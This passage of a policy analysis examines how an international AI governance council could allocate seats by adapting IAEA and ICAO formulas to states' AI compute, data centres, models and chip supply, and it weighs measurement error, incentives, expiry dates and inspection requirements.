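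| Who may join, as Guey and colleagues classify it | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any state | 4 | UN scientific panel and dialogue |
| States that share certain values | 4 | Council of Europe's AI convention |
| States in one region | 3 | African Union's AI strategy |
| Members of another kind of club | 3 | BRICS statement on AI |
| States with a certain capability | 1 | AI principles of the OECD |

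The last classification is doubtful. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries, but it chooses them for their market economies and democratic institutions and does not test their AI capability. If the OECD belongs in one of the other groups, none of the fifteen uses capability as its entry rule.

China designed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) for the countries that the Western groups leave out. Twenty-nine states, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). The organisation is independent of the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). By 9 November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua's Chinese service reported.

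Any state can join WAICO, but that does not determine who governs it. A month before the agreement was signed, Guey and colleagues gave the planned organisation one point out of five for its formal structure, which includes voting rules. The agreement later filled some of the gaps.

At the launch of WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of a governance initiative that China had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article from SESEC, an office that represents European standards bodies in China, says WAICO has a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The article does not give the size of the Council, a method of choosing its members or a voting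 rule, and it notes that WAICO was still finalising its leadership and governance.

The other founding members are unlikely to outvote China often, even though they could do so by 37 to 1 if all 38 sat on the Council with one vote each. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has much more AI technology to share than most of the others, whose technical capabilities SESEC calls limited. A leading state needs a reserved seat less when the other members have joined largely to get its help.

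In the same speech, Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "Every nation needs a seat at the table." This is the opposite of the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose. An organisation can easily give every nation a seat in its plenary, but that seat matters much less if a smaller board makes the decisions.

The UN's own AI bodies avoid the problem because neither can bind governments. General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) set up a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every UN member. The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints the panel's forty experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. A late draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limits both bodies to non-military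 matters.

No more than two panel members may have the same nationality, so the United States and China can hold at most four of the forty places between them, however many of the world's leading AI scientists they have. The IAEA, by contrast, guarantees places to the leading states.

The General Assembly approved the panel's first forty members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, over strong American objections (LexisNexis, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The panel can publish its assessments without American support, but a body that tried to limit the training of American models would need that support to do much.

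Al Jazeera reported that in November 2026 Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. If the overseers are to have real powers, governments will have to decide who appoints them and who can overrule them.

In the table below, only the chemical weapons council reserves seats for states on the basis of a technical measure.

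| Body | Who sits | Who chooses them | How votes count | How membership changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues | United States and China at first | The treaty names them | Consensus, with a veto for each member | Existing members must all agree |
| Intelsat's board from 1973 | Large investors, groups of smaller ones and some regional groups | Investment shares decide, except for the regional groups | By investment, up to 40% for one governor | Shares change with use of the satellites |
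| Chemical weapons Executive Council | 41 states, 16 of them for their chemical industries | All members, by election within regional quotas | One each; two-thirds of all 41 for matters of substance | Elections for two-year terms |
| WAICO's Council | Not specified by SESEC | Not specified by SESEC | Not specified by SESEC | Any state can join WAICO; no rule for Council seats in SESEC's account |
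| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, at most two of one nationality | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | No votes for states | New appointments every three years |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | No selection | No binding votes | Follows UN membership |

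## Applying the two formulas to frontier AI states

Suppose governments set up an AI body with a small council and copied its seat rules from the IAEA or ICAO. This section adapts both rules to AI and applies them to figures from 2025 and 2026 to see which frontier AI states would get a seat. Frontier AI states are those where the most capable systems could be built, or whose companies could build them. The exercise is an illustration, not anyone's proposal.

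An AI version of the IAEA's Article VI.A.1 would have the outgoing board designate the ten members most advanced in frontier AI, including the production of advanced chips. The board would then add the most advanced member from each area not represented among the ten. Chips replace source materials in this version because nobody can train a large model without chips.

### Ranking the states

Computing capacity is the obvious measure. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has three of the world's sixty or so largest AI data centres, according to *US dominates world's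 largest AI data centers as China places three in global top 60* (Liang, 2026).

Epoch AI's data on large clusters of AI chips are good enough to rank the United States first and China second, but not to determine which state is third or tenth. The data for May 2025 give the United States 74.5%, China 14.1%, the European Union 4.8%, Norway 1.8%, Japan 1.4% and all other countries together 3.5%. They cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and Epoch warns that a country's true share could easily differ by five points or more, which is over twice Norway's whole share.

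Other measures produce longer lists. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts data centres by country, as well as the "notable" models that Epoch selects for technical advances, historical significance or citations. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, collects plans for new data centres and measures them by the electricity they will use. On chip supply, Stanford names the leading makers, and MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* adds the dominant firms in chip design and manufacturing equipment.

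The table shows which states would be among the ten most advanced on each measure, before the board adds any seats for areas.

| State | Data centres, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 | Capacity planned by 2031 | Home of a dominant chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes (5,427) | Yes (50) | Yes (about 255 GW) | Yes (Nvidia, Micron) |
| China | Yes (449) | Yes (30) | Yes (about 55 GW) | No |
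| Canada | Yes (337) | Yes (1) | Yes (3.6 GW) | No |
| France | Yes (322) | Yes (1) | Yes (about 8 GW) | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes (523) | Yes (1) | No (under 2 GW) | Yes (Arm) |
| South Korea | No | Yes (5) | Yes (4 GW) | Yes (SK Hynix, Samsung) |
| Germany | Yes (529) | No | Tied for tenth (about 2 GW) | No |
| Japan | Yes (222) | No | No | Yes (Arm's owner) |
| Netherlands | Yes (298) | No | No (under 2 GW) | Yes (ASML) |
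| Australia | Yes (314) | No | No | No |
| Russia | Yes (251) | No | No | No |
| India | No (153) | No | Yes (5 GW) | No |
| Brazil | No (197) | No | Yes (2.5 GW) | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | Yes (5 GW) | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | Yes (3.5 GW) | No |
| Norway | No | No | Tied for tenth (about 2 GW) | No |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | Yes (TSMC) |

The planned figures for the United States, China and Europe come from Europe 2031's forecast. The rest come from company and government announcements, and some of the announced projects will never be built.

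Only the United States passes all four tests. China fails only the chip-supplier test, and it ranks first on a broader measure of supply. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* gives China 18% of the world's exports of AI-related goods, ahead of Taiwan with 12% and Hong Kong with 11%. But "AI-related" covers semiconductors and computing equipment in general, and most of Hong Kong's exports are re-exports.

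Canada and France also pass three tests, but each relies on a single model to pass the test for models. Stanford assigns a model to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author who works for an institution based there. One researcher's affiliation could therefore decide whether a state sits on the council. Stanford's chart of models in selected places includes only six states, if Hong Kong's one model counts as Chinese, so four of the ten designated seats would have no obvious claimant.

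### Adding the areas

If states are ranked by number of data centres, the top ten come from five of the eight areas in the draft list that the IAEA circulated in 1997. The seats for the other three areas would go to Brazil for Latin America, India for the Middle East and South Asia, and a country outside Stanford's top fifteen for Africa, making thirteen designated members.

If the African seat went to South Africa, these would be the same thirteen states that held designated seats on the IAEA Board in 2025–26. This match is a reason to distrust the measure, because the count seems to pick out large, rich economies, most of which also built reactors. It also ranks Germany ahead of China. Stanford points out that the count ignores the size of each facility, so a small server hall in Frankfurt counts as much as a campus with hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

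Planned capacity also gives thirteen designated members, but not all the same ones. The ten leading states include none from Eastern Europe, Africa, or South East Asia and the Pacific, so each of these areas gets a seat. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea gain seats, while Britain, Japan and the Netherlands lose theirs. Only Brazil, Canada, China, France, India and the United States are sure of a seat under both measures. Germany would have to beat Norway for tenth place, and Australia and Russia would depend on the seats for their areas.

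A government that expected to lose under one measure would therefore argue for another, as governments did over the IAEA's indicators in the 1990s. The United States and China could stay out of the argument, since both would get a seat under any plausible measure for the council as a whole.

### Two large states and a long tail

If the United States has 72% of the capacity and China 10%, the other eight designated members share at most 18%, or 2.25% each on average. The United States would have at least 32 times the average capacity of those eight.

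Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of all the shares. The inverse of the result is the number of equal-sized states that would give the same concentration. For the clusters of May 2025, with the European Union as one state and the smallest countries left out, the calculation is:

1 ÷ (0.745² + 0.141² + 0.048² + 0.018² + 0.014²) ≈ 1.7

By this measure, the world's AI capacity is more concentrated than it would be if two states each had half. Nuclear reactor capacity is much more spread out, with about a quarter of the world's total in the United States and about a sixth each in France and China.

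The ranking of models has the same gap after second place. Chinese models have lagged behind the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. South Korea is third with five notable models, but *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) lists it with Australia and Italy among the American allies that have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Catching up will be expensive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) projects that the leading system of 2030 will need two million chips, 9 GW of power and $200 billion of hardware if past trends continue.

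"The ten most advanced" would be a misleading name for the group, because only two of its members could build a frontier system and most of the others would be included to bring the number to ten. Requiring a minimum share of the world's capacity would be more accurate. If the minimum were 5%, the United States and China would qualify, and the European Union would be borderline if it counted as a state.

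There is still a case for seating more than two states. Epoch AI found that, in October 2026, the best model with downloadable weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If a dangerous ability spreads from a few companies to anyone with a good server in about half a year, rules agreed by two governments will not contain it for long. But this supports seating states that can control the spread, and ranking states by how advanced they are is a poor way to find them.

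### Three ballots for AI

ICAO's formula requires a definition of each part but no ranking. For AI, Part I would be the states of chief importance in frontier AI, Part II those that contribute most to the facilities it depends on, and Part III those that complete the geographic representation. A council half the size of ICAO's present one would have 20 seats, with five in Part I, six in Part II and nine in Part III.

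The United States and China would be natural candidates for Part I. South Korea, France, Britain, Canada and Japan could all compete for the other three places. As at ICAO, a state that lost could go straight on to the ballot for Part II. South Korea, for example, could lose in Part I as a developer of models and then win in Part II as a maker of memory chips. Under the IAEA's formula, the state in eleventh place would get a reserved seat only if its area had no other designated member.

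"Facilities" suits AI better than one might expect. A control tower in Norway is useful to foreign airlines, and a data centre in Norway can be useful to foreign AI companies in much the same way. But delegates would have to compare three very different contributions:

- chips and the machines that make them, which would favour Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan;
- data centres, which would favour the Gulf states, India and Malaysia;
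- electricity, which would favour countries with plenty of spare power, such as Norway and Canada.

At ICAO each delegate can weigh the contributions as they like, in secret, so the members would never have to agree on how to compare gigawatts with lithography machines. This is an advantage over designation by an agreed ranking, but nobody could predict the result or check that it has anything to do with AI.

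An election could also exclude the United States or China, the two states that matter most. If 193 states voted, 97 could keep either one off the council by leaving it off their ballots. ICAO could absorb Russia's loss of its Council seat in 2022 because most air traffic did not depend on Russia. An AI body without the United States would have little to govern, because the United States holds 72% of the computing power.

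### Reactors, airlines and AI companies

When the IAEA's founders ranked states, nuclear capability mostly belonged to governments. American law did not let private companies own enriched uranium or plutonium until 1964, so an American delegate in 1957 represented the owner of the material. By contrast, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The American government can regulate these companies, but it cannot promise their chips or models to another country as it once promised uranium.

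Airlines are a closer comparison for AI companies. The United States has no state airline but still belongs in Part I of the ICAO Council, because governments are responsible for private operators under the Chicago Convention. Every aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it, and that state certifies it as fit to fly. An AI body could work the same way, with each government licensing the companies under its jurisdiction.

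That government is harder to identify in AI than in aviation. An airline's headquarters, aircraft registrations and regulator are usually in one country. In AI, the company that uses the chips, the company that owns them and the data center that houses them can each be in a different country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of frontier systems do not own the chips they use. Epoch's data on clusters describe a plan for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, under which Oracle would lease the site and pass it on to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. All three companies are American, so the seat would go to the United States whichever company was counted, but a similar chain could run through three countries. Models, unlike aircraft, are also not registered in a country, and their weights can be moved abroad within hours.

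Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) shows how much this matters for smaller states. It divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records, for 47 countries and territories, which elements local companies supply and which are produced locally. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four are produced in Vietnam. Switzerland would therefore rank above Vietnam under a rule that counted companies, but below it under one that counted territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither link establishes government control, which a council member needs to keep its promises.

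### Hard cases

Whether the United Arab Emirates qualified for a reserved seat would depend entirely on whether the rule counted a state's companies or the computing capacity on its territory. G42, an Emirati company, is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 GW, and American companies will help run it. If the rule counted hosted capacity, the country would rank near the top without having produced a notable model in 2025. The Emirates control the land, the power supply and whether inspectors can enter, while the US government controls the export of the chips and the tenants control what runs on them. The researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a company can build anywhere and use its chips remotely.

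If states earned seats by hosting AI data centres, an American company choosing between Abu Dhabi and Gujarat for its next large site would also be choosing which government moved up the ranking. The Emirates have a better claim under Part II of the ICAO formula, which considers what a state provides to others, because inspectors would need the Emirati government's consent to enter the campus, even if that government knew little about the models inside.

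**Britain** has the opposite problem. Google DeepMind is based in London and does some of the world's leading research there, but Google has owned it since 2014. Stanford's count of notable models by organisation includes DeepMind's work in Google's total of twelve for 2025. Its count by country gives Britain one. If half of Google's models counted as British, Britain would pass South Korea and come third. The British government can regulate what DeepMind does in London and decide which foreign researchers get visas, but it cannot stop Google from training the next model in Iowa. A seat based on DeepMind would reflect Britain's expertise more than any power to carry out the council's decisions.

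The Netherlands would get a seat on the count of data centres, but it matters more as the home of ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Europe 2031 assumes that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031 and treats them as one of the main limits on the growth of computing power. If the Dutch government stopped exports, the machines already in Taiwan and South Korea would keep working for as long as ASML's customers could maintain them. The Netherlands can therefore slow future growth much more easily than it can stop a dangerous model this year. Its role in making these machines is still a stronger claim to a seat than its 298 data centres, but the board could recognise that claim only if the words "including the production of advanced chips" also covered the machines used to make the chips.

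Taiwan has the strongest claim of any place without a path to a seat. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and companies package nearly all of them on the island, which is why Epoch can use Taiwanese customs records to track them around the world. Both formulas select from member states, and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", which China accepted. That arrangement would be harder to repeat on a council where a seat would designate Taiwan as one of the world's ten most advanced states. If Taiwan could not have a seat, the council would set limits on chips without the government that regulates their main producer.

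The **European Union** would have to choose between joining as one member, which would rank third in AI clusters, and keeping separate votes for its member states, which might all be too small to measure reliably. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that all of Europe's major reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic.

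If states were ranked by number of data centres, a single seat for the European Union would reduce the Europeans' votes from three, held by France, Germany and the Netherlands, to one. The Union's five members in Stanford's top fifteen would give it at least 1,461 data centres, enough for second place. Brazil and Mexico would then move into the top ten, so Latin America would no longer need a seat of its own and the number of designated members would fall from thirteen to twelve. The member states would probably prefer three insecure seats to one secure seat, unless the council gave the Union more than one vote.

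Some states keep their best systems secret. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because little information is public. American data also have gaps. Epoch's list includes a Microsoft system in Iowa, cut off from the internet, on which American intelligence agencies analyse top-secret material, but does not give its size.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022) reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total. Depending on how many were smuggled, that total could be between 1.6 and 2.9 million. Epoch leaves out foreign data centres that Chinese customers use remotely. American rules generally allowed this use until 19 November 2026, when a new rule began to require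 licences for many such sites, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Secrecy could easily change which state ranks tenth, but it would not change China's place, because even the lowest estimate leaves China far ahead of the third state. A council could insist on counting only capacity that it had verified, as Spain proposed for reactors in 1982. States would then have to choose between their secrets and their rank. Some governments would keep their secrets, which could leave the council without a state that had one of the world's most dangerous systems.

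### How quickly a ranking goes out of date

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Juniewicz and You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. It therefore grows by a factor of 2.5 over a one-year designated term at the IAEA, and by a factor of almost 16 over the three years between ICAO elections. The computing capacity of the largest single site has grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, the largest site at the time of one ICAO-style election would have about 3% of the computing capacity of the largest site at the next.

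The ranking of the leading states has changed much less than their amounts of capacity. The United States had about three-quarters of the capacity in 2025 and a slightly larger share of the new capacity in 2026. Neither yearly designation nor an election every three years would have changed which states were at the top.

Lower in the ranking, the order of states can change between two elections. Epoch finds that the largest data centre sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank countries by how profitable new data centres would be there. A one-year delay drops the United States from first place to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If India sped up its projects by a year, it would rise from fifth to second. These results suggest that changes in permits and grid connections could soon affect rankings of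 capacity as well.

Yearly designation is therefore frequent enough, provided the outgoing board compares the states afresh each year. The IAEA's Board has the power to do this but seems to use it rarely. A three-year term would leave some states on the council after others had overtaken them, which is tolerable if a seat is also meant to give governments time to learn the job.

The slowness of treaty amendments is the serious problem. ICAO's latest enlargement took almost ten years, and the IAEA's 1999 amendment has still not entered into force. Belfield notes that training GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing as training GPT-2 four years earlier, and that another jump of the same size is possible by 2030. If a treaty defined an advanced state by a fixed amount of computing, it could go from admitting no states to admitting almost all of them before its members could amend it. Founders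 would do better to put the measure in an annex that the council can change, although council members could then adjust the test that decides their own seats.

Growth in the world's AI capacity may also slow. Europe 2031 forecasts that it will fall from about 2.2 times a year today to 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because of bottlenecks in chipmaking. A ranking would then stay accurate for longer, and the states that held seats when growth slowed would be harder to displace.

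### Automatic re-ranking

The body could recalculate the ranking every year and assign the seats by it, instead of letting governors choose. No government would then have to vote against another, and the outgoing board could not reappoint itself.

Under a formula, measurement errors can change which states hold seats. Suppose the tenth state really has 1.1% of the world's capacity and the eleventh has 1.0%, and that the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the eleventh state will rank above the tenth 44% of the time. A seat could pass between them almost at random, unlike the IAEA Board seat that Argentina and Brazil hold in turn by arrangement.

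Requiring a challenger to lead by a full percentage point would help, because the eleventh state would then wrongly displace the tenth only about 6% of the time. But a challenger that was really half a point ahead would have only a 24% chance of getting its seat in any year, so the margin would protect incumbents even if a computer did the ranking.

Automatic rules would also give governments a reason to build data centres. In a model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre more than $500 million, or just over 5% of its value, so the whole facility is worth roughly $10 billion. On the figures for planned capacity, Germany would need about 0.6 GW more to catch up with Brazil, which at the same rate means facilities worth some $60 billion. No government would spend that on a council seat alone, but one might offer quicker permits to a company that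 was going to build somewhere anyway, and skip some of the environmental or security checks. If announced projects counted, a government could rise in the ranking before anything was built.

This incentive is particularly bad for a body concerned with safety. Suppose the council asked its members to limit large training runs, and one of them closed a cluster in response. That member's rank would fall, and a less cooperative state might take its seat. To avoid this, the formula would have to keep counting capacity that a state had shut down at the council's request.

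### Expiry dates and outside assessors

The founders could let the reserved seats lapse after, say, ten years unless two-thirds of all members voted to renew them. Inaction would then end the reserved seats, whereas at the IAEA it helps to preserve them. In a body of 180 states, renewal would take 120 votes, so 61 governments could end the reserved seats by not voting.

The United States or China might refuse to join if a minority of members could remove its guaranteed seat, or might threaten to leave as each renewal deadline approached. Smaller states could use the same deadline to demand money or access to models in return for renewal. A longer term would make such bargaining less frequent but would keep an outdated formula in force for longer. The founders could also let the guarantee expire for most of the ten seats and keep it for the two largest states, but that would make their privilege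 much harder to disguise.

An independent assessor would address the suspicion that the outgoing board favours its own members. It would publish its marks and the reasons for them, and a state that narrowly missed a seat could appeal, as states can over the ILO's list of industrial powers. The drawbacks include the need for a permanent staff and a quarrel over who appoints it.

The assessor would still have to make political choices, such as which unit to use. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, 10% of their computing power or 11.5% of the electricity capacity that supplies them, and Europe 2031 puts China's share in H100-equivalents at only about 5%. These estimates also cover different periods and include different chips. China would rank second on nearly any of these measures, but the same choices could easily decide which state ranks ninth or tenth.

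Good data would also be hard to get. Epoch uses satellite images and permits to follow 86 sites, which hold about 44% of the world's AI computing power, so an assessor using its data would have to guess about the rest. Even less information is available about models. According to Stanford, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and several leading companies no longer disclose the size of their training data. Without a legal right to ask companies for such information, the assessor would have to rely mostly on what is public.

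### Seats for states that accept inspection

The body could reserve its capability-based seats for states that open their large data centres to inspectors. Belfield suggests a similar bargain for companies, which could build up huge numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted oversight. Requiring inspections for seats would give the assessor better data. It would also prevent a state from judging others under rules it had refused for itself, which six designated members of the IAEA Board can do.

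Inspection may be easier to organise for AI than for nuclear technology. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each type of export-controlled nuclear good, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Inspectors could concentrate on a few suppliers and perhaps ten developers.

A rule that ranked states by their inspected capacity would put little pressure on the states that most need inspecting. China could hide four-fifths of its 10% share and still have more inspected capacity than Norway, even if Norway opened all its sites. The United States could keep every military system secret and still rank first. To have any effect on these states, the rule would have to require access to all sites above a certain size and deny a seat to any state that refused.

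Such a rule could leave the most important seats empty. If the United States refused, the council would lose the state with nearly three-quarters of the computing power, and China would have less reason to accept inspectors. The founders would then face strong pressure to exempt military sites. An exemption might bring both countries in, but each could move its most dangerous work to those sites and keep its seat.
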